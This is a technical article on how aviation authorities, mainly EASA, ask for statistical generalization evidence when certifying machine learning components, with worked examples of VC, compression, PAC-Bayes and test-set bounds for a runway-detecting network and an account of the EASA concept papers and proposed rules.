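# Generalization evidence in the certification of machine learning for aircraft and road vehicles

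## What certification asks of software, and why learned components need statistical evidence

In aircraft certification, an aviation authority checks that a design meets the safety rules before approving it. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both have long-established methods for software that programmers write by hand. In machine learning, a training algorithm instead adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, often a neural network with millions of them, until the outputs match a large set of examples. Developers want such models for tasks that are hard to capture in hand-written rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. The difficulty for certification is generalization, meaning whether a model that performs well on the examples its developers collected will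 perform as well on the inputs it receives in service. Car makers face the same difficulty under separate standards.

### Severity and the rigor of development

In an aircraft safety assessment, engineers list the ways each function could fail, called "failure conditions", and assign each one a severity class based on its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule for systems on large airplanes, gives an allowable average probability for each class. The last column of the table shows the assurance level usually assigned to each class under SAE's ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems.

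| Severity | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
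| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed, as a round number, to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or less than one accident per billion flight hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

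Engineers can support such numbers for a pump or a sensor with failure records, because physical parts break at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and produces a wrong output whenever the triggering input arrives. Exhaustive testing could find such errors in simple systems, but the FAA acknowledges that in complex ones it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants then use development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The activities become more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe, with assurance levels rising from E to A.

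Level A therefore describes how people developed the software. DO-178C, the standard that both authorities accept for airborne software, attaches no failure rate to any level, and no feasible test campaign could confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour anyway. The system safety analysis combines failure probabilities for hardware with an assurance level for software. This is slightly awkward, but the industry understands it well.

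Learned components have so far been confined to the lower levels of this scale. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA limits initial applications of supervised learning (training on labeled examples) to components below levels A and B, and those of unsupervised learning to level D. Designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item by backing it up with an independent one, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine learning constituent, the bounded part of a system that contains the learned models and their data processing.

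### Why the usual checks lose their grip

Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do and refine those requirements until each is small enough to implement. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must explain any code that has no requirement.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests have executed. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. A gap in coverage may mean that someone forgot a test or a requirement, or that the code does something no requirement calls for.

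This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because a network that mistakes taxiways for runways would get the same coverage score as one that does not. The program that runs a network is a few short loops that multiply inputs by weights, add up the products and apply a simple function to each sum. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. Many networks do contain a branch that replaces negative sums with zero, but a single image will normally test both outcomes, since some neurons have positive sums and others negative ones.

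Tracing also works poorly for learned components, because nobody can pick out one weight among millions and name the requirement it implements. The requirements themselves are hard to refine. "Detect the runway", for example, has no obvious translation into statements about pixels, and in practice the training examples partly specify what a runway looks like.

Standards bodies, which are committees of industry engineers and regulators, write the detailed methods, and the authorities decide whether to accept them. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe jointly publish the airborne software standard as DO-178C and ED-12C. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from SAE International, the engineering society behind ARP4754, reviews whether the existing software, hardware and system standards suit machine learning development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues,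 it concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint working group to write a dedicated standard for machine learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first", with the FAA deciding what evidence is required project by project. EASA's 2024 paper gives non-binding objectives and suggested methods for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA has since put out for consultation a further version that extends to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and EASA (2026) lists a formal rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07.

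### The W-shaped process

EASA addresses the gap with learning assurance, the planned activities by which an applicant shows that it has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the learned component meets its requirements. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the applicant verifies the model twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft.

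1. **Requirements.** The applicant states what the constituent must do, how well, and under which conditions, and sets quality requirements for the data.
2. **Data management.** The applicant collects, labels and cleans the examples, checks them against those requirements and divides them into separate sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the applicant chooses the type of model, the training algorithm and the performance measures. An objective numbered LM-04, a request for quantifiable generalization bounds, belongs to this step.
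4. **Training.** The applicant fits the model, measures it on data kept aside for the purpose, and tries other settings until the performance is good enough.
5. **Learning process verification.** The applicant measures the chosen model on test data and examines its stability under small input changes and its behavior in adverse conditions. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. **Implementation.** The applicant converts the trained model into an "inference model" that can run on the aircraft's hardware.
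7. **Inference model verification and integration.** The applicant repeats the evaluation on the converted model, checks that the conversion has preserved its properties, and connects it to the sensors and the rest of the system.
8. **Closing checks.** The applicant confirms that the data and the verification work really covered what they had to cover, and then verifies the constituent's requirements in the complete system by conventional methods.

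If the result in step 5 is poor, the applicant returns to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data, in which case the next attempt needs a new test set.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specified operating conditions under which the learned component must work. Aviation has always defined operating conditions for whole systems, but a learned component needs them in finer detail. For a camera-based runway detector, the ODD would include image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, as well as weather and time of day. EASA defines the ODD by the ranges of such parameters and by their distribution, and lets the range of one depend on the value of another. The distribution matters because two airlines could fly within the same ranges, one mostly at noon in clear air and the other mostly at dusk in haze, and the same detector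 could have quite different error rates for them.

The other idea is to divide the data into three sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to choose among candidate models and settings, and the test set to verify the chosen model. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. The sets are separate because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on some data can no longer use those data as an unbiased test. The word "validation" misleads people from conventional engineering, where it means checking that the requirements are the right ones.

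### What a generalization bound states

Suppose each mistake has a score, say 1 for an image in which the detector misplaces the runway and 0 for any other image. Let R be the model's expected error in operation, its average score over the whole distribution of inputs it will meet. Let R̂ be its average error on the developer's data. The generalization gap is the difference between them. The developer can calculate R̂ but can never observe R, and a generalization bound is a way of limiting the distance between the two:

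P( |R − R̂| < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the gap is smaller than ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. The margin of error is ε, and δ is the risk that the developer drew a misleading sample. If δ is 0.05 and 100 developers each collected fresh data and followed the same procedure, we would expect at most five of them to end up with a false claim about their gap. It does not mean that one approach in twenty will go wrong.

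R is also only an average. If snow-covered runways make up 1% of operations and the detector fails on all of them, that adds one percentage point to R. A tight bound on R therefore does not rule out complete failure in a small part of the ODD, which is one reason the W-shaped process has separate checks for coverage and adverse conditions.

The simplest bound to obtain is a test-set bound, an upper limit on the error of one fixed model from its results on data that played no part in building it. Each test point is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the question is how far the observed frequency can stray from the true one. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives an answer for n independent test points and any score between 0 and 1:

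P( R − R̂ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the practical form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For a margin of ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the required number of test points is n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) = 2.996 / 0.0002, or about 15,000. If the runway detector fails on 300 of 15,000 independent test images, its observed error is 2%, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its error in operation is at most 3%. This margin is one-sided, which suits a safety case because only an upper bound on the error is needed. A two-sided margin would require about 18,400 points.

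Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the requirement only to about 34,500 points. Narrowing the margin takes much more data because n grows with the square of 1/ε. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.001 requires about 1.5 million points. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when errors are rare. With no failures in 15,000 tests, an exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.02% per image, far below the 1% that Hoeffding gives. That is a respectable rate for a vision system, but still far from those in the bottom rows of the severity table.

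This calculation does not depend on the size of the network or on how its developers trained it. A complexity-based bound instead uses the training data to put an upper limit on the gap. This is harder because training selects the model that happens to fit those examples. If a developer picks the best of k candidate models on the same data, the chosen model may have scored well by luck, so the bound has to hold for all k at once, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). With 1,000 candidates, the example requires about 49,500 data points instead of 15,000.

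A neural network has a practically unlimited number of possible weight settings, so a bound can't be based on counting them. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in a family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A bound based on the VC dimension needs no separate test set and covers whichever model the training algorithm picks, but it is loose. Under the VC formula that EASA gives, a family with a VC dimension of one million, trained on 100 million examples, has a limit of about 0.23 on the gap between its error on the training data and its error on new data. That limit is too loose for a developer who needs to show an error of 2% or 3%.

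### Three conditions on the evidence

The test-set calculation is short and its mathematics is beyond dispute. An authority has to judge whether its assumptions hold for a particular aircraft and dataset.

The first assumption is that the test data come from the operational distribution. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution the test points came from, so 15,000 images from sunny airfields support a claim only about sunny airfields. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Brat objects that the methods EASA suggested assume a shared distribution. Brat considers this fairly likely for predicting climb and descent rates, because past and future flights produce similar telemetry, but not for runway identification, and warns that assuming it there would lead to high overconfidence.

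The draws must also be independent. Together with the first assumption, this makes the data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each point is a separate draw from the same distribution. Video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 15,000 frames cover a little over eight minutes of flying, perhaps two or three approaches to the same runway in the same light, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. Brat also notes that when developers scatter frames from one video across the training and test sets, the test images closely resemble training images and the measured accuracy comes out too high. The appropriate value of n for the bound may be closer to the number of flights than to the number of frames.

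Finally, the developer must freeze the model before the test. If the developer adjusts the network in response to the test results and tests it again on the same images, the test set becomes another validation set and the simple formula no longer applies. Compressing the network afterwards to fit the aircraft's processor also changes the model, so the W-shaped process includes a second evaluation after conversion. EASA also excludes models that keep learning in service, so the approved model stays the same from one flight to the next.

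## EASA's request for quantifiable generalization bounds

Objective LM-04 in EASA's 2024 concept paper reads in full, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA gives a formula for such a bound but concedes that it rarely produces a useful number for a neural network. The agency has since proposed formal rules on AI and drafted a new version of the concept paper that splits LM-04 into two objectives.

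### The status of the concept papers

EASA published the first version, Issue 01, in December 2021. It covered "Level 1" AI, the agency's term for systems that assist a person. Issue 02 added "Level 2" systems, which work in a team with people. EASA published Issue 02 on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

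In both issues, EASA states an objective and, where it can, adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept as showing that the applicant has met the objective. In 2021 EASA expected certification projects and industry standards to supply the missing methods. By 2024 it had added a research project, MLEAP, to these sources and expected its results to refine the method for LM-04. EASA was therefore asking for bounds while researchers were still working out how an applicant might provide them.

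Neither issue of the concept paper is binding. European aviation law starts with the Basic Regulation of 2018, to which the European Commission adds more detailed binding rules. EASA publishes certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material to explain how to satisfy the law. The concept papers come at an earlier stage than any of these EASA documents. EASA does not consider Issue 02 definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

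EASA says it may cite the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and one applicant will handle a point that existing rules do not settle. LM-04 could therefore become a requirement for an applicant's neural network project even though no regulation contains it.

### Three objectives in Issue 02

Issue 02 has three objectives that deal directly with performance on new data:

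- **LM-04**, in the preparation before training: provide quantifiable generalization bounds.
- **LM-09**, in the verification after training: evaluate the trained model on the test set, record the result and feed it back to the safety assessment.
- **LM-14**, also in the verification after training: use the test set to check the bounds offered under LM-04, and keep the evidence.

Together they describe a sensible experiment in which the applicant predicts how far performance could fall on new data, measures the performance, and compares it with the prediction.

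EASA defines the generalization gap as the distance between two errors:

G = | E_out − E_in |

E_out is the expected error in operation, and E_in is the error on the training set. This definition of E_in is narrower than "error during development", which affects the size of the gap. A large network can memorize its training examples and reach an E_in of zero while still failing on 5% of new images, a gap of 5 percentage points. A developer who instead compared the error in operation with the error on the test set would expect almost no gap, because the network would also fail on about 5% of the test images.

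The bound has the same probabilistic form as before, with δ as the risk of drawing a misleading training set. EASA describes training sets as samples from the "input space", which is only the set of possible inputs. The theory also requires the operational distribution over that set.

EASA does not set a value for ε or δ under LM-04. In a related objective, LM-02, it leaves the applicant to define acceptable levels for measures such as bias, stability and robustness, because those levels depend on the use. A proof that the gap is below 50 percentage points would satisfy the literal wording of LM-04, since it is a quantifiable bound. Any need for a tighter bound has to come from the safety assessment, which requires a usable error rate.

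### Working through the VC formula

EASA's example of a bound uses the VC dimension, the measure of a model family's richness introduced above. For a family with VC dimension d and a training set of N examples, the formula is:

G < √( ( d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ) ) / N )

The first term under the root corresponds to the ln(k) in the earlier bound for the best of k candidate models. Nobody can count a network's weight settings, but many of them give identical answers on any fixed set of examples, so it is enough to count the different patterns of answers. With d examples or fewer, the family may produce every possible pattern, so the count can double with each new example. Above d examples the growth slows, and the number of patterns on m examples is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size, which makes m equal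 to 2N. The logarithm of the count is then at most d·(ln(2N/d) + 1).

EASA's version leaves out the "+ 1" and a small constant that textbooks usually put next to δ. This makes its results slightly optimistic, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Suppose d is one million, δ is 0.05 and the developer wants a gap below 0.01. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

N = 10¹⁰ × ln(2N/10⁶) + 30,000

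N appears on both sides, so the easiest way to solve for it is to guess a value and substitute. A guess of 10¹¹ on the right gives 1.22 × 10¹¹ on the left. Substituting that result gives 1.24 × 10¹¹, and further rounds barely change it. The developer therefore needs about 124 billion training examples, or about 135 billion with the missing "+ 1" restored. EASA does not state the base of the logarithm, so this calculation uses the natural logarithm, as is usual. Base 10 would still require 50 billion examples.

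A camera recording 30 frames per second would take 131 years to collect 124 billion images, even if neighboring frames counted as independent examples.

Almost all of this sample size is due to d, the VC dimension. δ, which sets the confidence level, contributes only the 30,000 in the equation, and reducing it from 0.05 to one in a billion would add only about 177,000 examples. One million is not an unusually large value for d. In common networks that replace negative sums with zero, the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers. A network with 100,000 weights in ten layers probably has a VC dimension of around one million, and many vision networks are far larger.

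The table compares the VC formula with the test-set bound from Hoeffding's inequality, both at 95% confidence.

| Desired margin | Training examples needed, VC formula with d = 10⁶ | Test examples needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 730 million | 150 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 billion | 600 |
| 0.01 | 124 billion | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 17 trillion | 1.5 million |

The VC column bounds the gap between training error and operational error for every model in the family at once, while the Hoeffding column bounds how far one frozen model's operational error can exceed its test error. If a developer intends to install only one frozen model, the VC bound also covers an enormous number of models that will never be installed.

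The VC formula is more useful for small models. A gap of 0.01 requires roughly 124,000 training examples per unit of VC dimension, so ten million examples would support a VC dimension of about 80. A linear classifier, which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, has a VC dimension of one more than its number of inputs. A developer could therefore use the formula for a linear classifier that takes 79 sensor readings, but a model this simple is unlikely to be able to detect runways in photographs.

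### EASA's fallback

Drawing on a 2020 report it wrote with the Swiss company Daedalean, EASA accepts that such bounds are often too high to be useful for neural networks and other large models, unless the applicant has "an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out that applicants will have sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

EASA mentions model compression as one way to get a better bound. If a developer can replace a large network with a simpler one that behaves almost identically, the bound improves because the simpler network belongs to a less complex family of models. In the 2018 paper that EASA cites for this idea, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, so the developer would have to install that version. This is less of a burden in aviation than elsewhere, since developers often compress networks anyway to fit them on the aircraft's processor.

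In the meantime, EASA suggests that applicants use bounds that do not depend on model complexity and that they can obtain during testing. EASA notes one drawback, which is that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training data. Given the figures in the table, this drawback is well worth accepting, because at a margin of 0.01 the test-set bound needs about eight million times fewer examples than the VC formula.

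A test-set bound can also limit the gap as EASA defines it, and the applicant doesn't need to know the network's VC dimension to calculate it. The runway detector that failed on 2% of 15,000 independent test images had an operational error of at most 3%, with 95% confidence. If it also fails on 0.5% of its training images, its operational error is at most 2.5 percentage points above its training error.

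### What LM-04 adds to measuring test performance

If the applicant uses the fallback, LM-04 closely resembles LM-09, because both rely on the same frozen model, test images and failure count.

LM-04 mainly adds an allowance for chance. Under LM-09, EASA asks for the measured performance, but the wording does not require a confidence level. A detector that fails on 10 of 500 images and one that fails on 300 of 15,000 both have a measured error of 2%, but an exact binomial calculation gives 95% upper limits of about 3.4% and 2.2%. A safety engineer who receives only the 2% figure cannot tell which case applies. LM-04 usefully gives EASA a reason to ask for the upper limit, although this is a standard statistical confidence limit that can be calculated without learning theory.

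LM-04 could also make the applicant plan the test properly. EASA places the objective before training, when there are no test results from which to give an upper limit on the error. The applicant can still calculate the margin from the planned number of test images and the chosen confidence level. An applicant who commits to 15,000 images and 95% confidence at the start cannot later stop testing at a convenient moment or present 500 images as sufficient. The timing is still awkward, because EASA asks for the bound before the applicant can complete the method EASA suggests.

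The fallback weakens LM-14 more. With a VC bound, the prediction comes from the training data and the test data provide a separate check. If the measured gap is well above the predicted limit, the applicant should suspect that the test images came from different conditions than the training images, rather than a fault in the mathematics. This check would be useful, but a loose bound makes it very insensitive. With a limit of 0.23 and a training error of 1%, the test error could reach 24% before the measured gap exceeded the limit.

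Checking the observed test error against a test-set bound is circular. The applicant calculates the bound by adding a margin to that same error, so the error is always below the bound and the comparison cannot reveal a mistake. A real check would need a second independent test set, and the applicant would probably do better to combine both sets and report one tighter bound.

Under LM-09, EASA also asks applicants to explain any difference between the performance measures they report there and those they used for LM-04. Such differences are likely because Hoeffding's inequality and the VC formula above work most simply when each answer is right or wrong, while the safety assessment may depend on how many meters off the estimated runway position is. The applicant can set a threshold and count every larger deviation as a failure. The bound then limits how often the detector's error exceeds the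 threshold, but not by how much.

EASA also asks for evidence about generalization other than bounds. Under LM-07-SL, applicants should choose a type of model that is complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that its behavior depends heavily on the particular training sample. EASA suggests resampling, such as training the model several times and leaving out a different part of the data each time. Under LM-11, applicants should analyze whether small changes to the training data, such as replaced examples or labeling errors, alter the result. In learning theory, a training algorithm that is stable in a suitably strict sense has its own generalization bound, so work on LM-11 could in principle support LM-04. However, that kind of stability is difficult to show for a large neural network, and a handful of retraining runs would not prove it.

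### Why unsupervised learning stays at low assurance levels

In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unlabeled data. For example, a maintenance system might sort engine vibration records into groups in the hope that one group contains engines that are about to fail. Unlike a supervised model's predictions, these groups can't be compared with correct answers, so E_in and E_out have no natural definition.

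A developer can choose a substitute, such as the average distance between a record and the center of its group. Learning theory can bound how much that average will change on new data. But a stable average does not show that the groups separate healthy engines from failing ones, which is what matters for safety.

As a first step, EASA limits unsupervised learning to level D for airborne items and to the low levels SWAL 4 and AL 5 for air traffic management systems. One of the main reasons it gives is the difficulty of meeting LM-04 and LM-14. These limits are the clearest practical consequence of the request for bounds in Issue 02. Supervised neural networks cannot meet LM-04 with the VC formula either, but they can fall back on labeled test sets, and EASA allows them at higher levels.

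To get around part of the problem, EASA suggests that the applicant could label the data sets after the unsupervised training, train a supervised model that mirrors the original, and use it as evidence for some of the objectives. A test-set bound would be easy to calculate for the supervised model, but the applicant would still have to show that the two models agree on new data and that the labels describe something relevant to safety.

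### The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07

EASA took the first formal step from guidance to regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its proposal for specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for safety-related AI.

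The requirements in Section 2 are general. They include suitable and sufficiently representative data, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but they do not mention generalization bounds. If a bound becomes part of the aviation rules, it will be because EASA considers it a good way to show accuracy, and EASA could drop it without contradicting the Act.

EASA took Issue 02 as the basis for the rulemaking task in its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It planned a general framework with acceptable means of compliance and guidance, followed by changes to the rules for individual parts of aviation. It intends to amend several regulations, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations, drones, air traffic management and aerodromes.

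NPA 2025-07 covers the general part of the framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation on Level 1 and Level 2 AI, with a second NPA planned for 2026 to apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 has no legal force as a proposal. EASA can adopt its own specifications and guidance by decision, but to change the Commission's regulations, it has to issue an opinion and the Commission has to act on it.

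It is less clear how much of LM-04 survives in the proposal. EASA's public descriptions emphasize data and testing. In statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the agency lists training, validation and test data that represent the operating conditions, independence between those sets, verification of performance and robustness, and monitoring in service. It also intends to limit the criticality of AI systems at first and to prohibit learning during operation. It does not mention quantifiable bounds, but this omission is weak evidence that EASA has dropped them, because a trade article is unlikely to discuss one technical objective among many. The decision to build on Issue 02 suggests that some version of LM-04 will appear in the detailed means of compliance.

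The second NPA seems to be late. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed its recent work on AI, including NPA 2025-07 and the new draft of the concept paper. The list did not include a second NPA, an opinion to the Commission or a response to the comments on NPA 2025-07.

The underlying law may also change. Ten days after EASA published the NPA, the Council of the EU received the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposes amending the AI Act and the aviation Basic Regulation to make the AI rules simpler to apply.

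### The split in Proposed Issue 03

EASA continued to revise the concept paper alongside the rulemaking. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft covers new AI techniques and "Level 3" systems, which can operate with little or no human involvement. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper, and it is advisory, like the earlier versions.

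The draft also renumbers the objectives. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions while preparing a certification argument for a collision-avoidance system at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They found that EASA had split LM-04 into S-LM-06, for bounds that the applicant can give before testing the model (a priori), and SU-LM-14, for bounds that use the test results (a posteriori).

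| Issue 02 (2024) | Content | Proposed Issue 03 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide generalization bounds | S-LM-06 (a priori) and SU-LM-14 (a posteriori) |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test set | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-14 | Verify the bounds on the test set | SU-LM-14 |

The change fixes the awkward timing in Issue 02 by letting an applicant with a test-set bound present it after the test, under SU-LM-14. Because LM-14 maps to the same objective, the applicant would no longer have to present the bound in one place and then "verify" it in another with the data that produced it.

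The letters at the start of each objective's number appear to show which kinds of learning it covers, with S for supervised and U for unsupervised. If so, EASA would no longer ask for an a priori bound for unsupervised models but would still expect evidence of generalization after testing. That would be a reasonable response to the problem of defining an error without labels, but it would not solve the problem.

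The a priori objective, S-LM-06, remains difficult to meet. Christensen and colleagues argue that the bounds from statistical learning theory are still too loose to satisfy it for large neural networks. For their own system, they check every point on a finite grid of inputs instead of sampling, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. They consider this enough for SU-LM-14 because the generalization gap on the grid is zero, but they do not claim that it satisfies S-LM-06. EASA has not endorsed either conclusion.

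An applicant with a small model could meet S-LM-06 with a VC or similar bound. For a large vision network, the most practical a priori statement would be a commitment to a test-set size, a confidence level and the resulting margin. This would make the later test more credible, but it would not predict the network's performance, and EASA might reasonably decide that a plan for a test is not a generalization bound.

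## The EASA and Daedalean reports on neural network assurance

EASA took its W-shaped process and its doubts about complexity-based bounds from research with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that develops camera-based flight systems. The two organizations published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) in March 2020 and CoDANN II in May 2021. These reports brought statistical learning theory into European aviation guidance.

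### Authors and contracts

EASA and Daedalean worked under Innovation Partnership Contracts, which the agency uses to study new technologies with companies. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. It produced a 135-page report and a 104-page public extract. The bibliography of *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists nine authors for the report.

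*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which was carried out under a contract dated 30 June 2020 and turned to a system that detects other aircraft. Six of the authors worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean. Three from each organisation had also written the first report, including Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's founder and chief executive. The January 2024 reissue added an appendix on graphics processors (GPUs), but the research it describes dates from 2021. According to a disclaimer, nothing in the report is binding advice or creates expectations about a future approval.

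### The families of bounds

In CoDANN, EASA and Daedalean surveyed ways to limit a network's error on new data. Some use the complexity of the model family, some use testing, and some combine the two.

| Kind of bound | What determines its size | Main difficulty for a vision network |
|---|---|---|
| VC | Number of training examples; weights and layers in the network | Needs an impossible number of images |
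| Compression | Number of training examples; size of the compressed network | Still needs billions of images, and covers only the compressed version |
| PAC-Bayes | Number of training examples; how much training changed the choice of weights | Covers a network whose weights vary at random |
| Test-set | Number of test examples; errors on them | Needs a large, independent and representative test set |

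Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second could have around 100 million weights. Even if its VC dimension were only 100 million, the VC formula in EASA's concept paper would require about 12 trillion training images for a generalization gap below 0.01.

Compression bounds replace the VC dimension with the length of a file. If a developer can store a network in b bits, it is one of at most 2ᵇ networks that such a file could describe. Putting k = 2ᵇ into the earlier bound for the best of k candidates gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

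R − R̂ ≤ √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples. The developer must fix the file format before seeing those examples. Suppose that the 100-million-weight detector takes up 100 megabytes and the developer manages to shrink it to one megabyte, or eight million bits. With ten million training images, the limit on the gap is still about 0.53. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 28 billion images, which is far fewer than the VC formula requires but just as unrealistic.

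"PAC" in PAC-Bayes stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer chooses one probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data, called the prior P, and another after training, called the posterior Q. In a common form, the bound is

average R ≤ average R̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The averages are over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If a network still works with noise added to its weights, the developer can choose a broad Q, which usually lies closer to P and gives a tighter bound. However, the guarantee applies to the average over these noisy networks. An aircraft carries one network with fixed weights, so the applicant would have to install a randomized network or find a further argument for the fixed one.

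EASA fell back on testing because a test-set bound has no term for model complexity, and the agency had no obvious alternative.

Cima and colleagues point out that most complexity-based bounds depend on the model family, the data and the final error, but not on how the training algorithm found the weights. An authority using such a bound would therefore not have to trust the algorithm or the very large software packages that run it. A test-set bound has the same advantage.

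### Bounds since 2020

Researchers had computed non-trivial error bounds for image networks before CoDANN. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into two groups. Their PAC-Bayes bound on its error was about 16%, while its measured error was about 3%. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with compression to show that a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories had an error of at most 96.5%. This bound was non-trivial, because random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but it was too loose to be useful in safety engineering.

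Sanae Lotfi and colleagues lowered the bound for the same collection of photographs to 93.5% in 2022. They reached about 41% by using part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. Much of that improvement came from holding data back, as is done with a test set.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues judged learning-theory bounds too loose for large networks, the same verdict as in 2020. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) draws on research into both generalization bounds and proofs of how networks respond to changed inputs. Non-trivial bounds for vision networks exist, but the published figures for large ones are far from the 2% or 3% that a runway detector might need.

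### From the training computer to the aircraft

A bound applies to a particular network, and the network installed on the aircraft is rarely the same as the one that was trained. Developers usually train on GPUs with proprietary drivers and very large software packages. One of these packages, TensorFlow, had more than 9,500 C++ source files when Cima and colleagues counted them in April 2021. The aircraft needs hardware and software that an authority can examine, so the developer has to convert the network and often shrink it.

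Shrinking a neural network can change its outputs. Developers can quantize the network, which replaces 32-bit numbers with less precise ones, typically 8-bit integers. They can also prune it by removing weights that contribute little, usually followed by more training. Even converting the network for new hardware without shrinking it can alter results slightly, because computers round after each operation and the new hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

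Cima and colleagues set out conditions under which a guarantee for the trained network f would carry over to the deployed network g. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
2. The distance between g(x) and f(x) is below ε for every possible input x.
3. g and f agree, or are close, on average over the operational distribution.

Under condition 1, every property of f holds for g, but rounding alone usually makes this condition impossible to meet. Condition 2 limits the loss of accuracy to a fixed amount. If the trained network's estimate of the runway position is off by at most 3 meters on average, and conversion never moves an estimate by more than half a meter, the deployed network's average error is at most 3.5 meters. The half-meter limit must hold for every image a camera could produce. No test can cover them all, so the applicant would need a mathematical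 proof.

Condition 3 is much easier to check, because the applicant can run the trained and deployed networks on the same sample and count disagreements. If the networks agree on all of 3,000 independent images from the operational distribution, they disagree on at most about 0.1% of operational images, with 95% confidence. If the trained network's error is at most 3%, the deployed network's error is then at most 3.1%. The confidence in this combined claim drops to 90%, since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. The comparison needs no labels, so the applicant could use ordinary flight footage.

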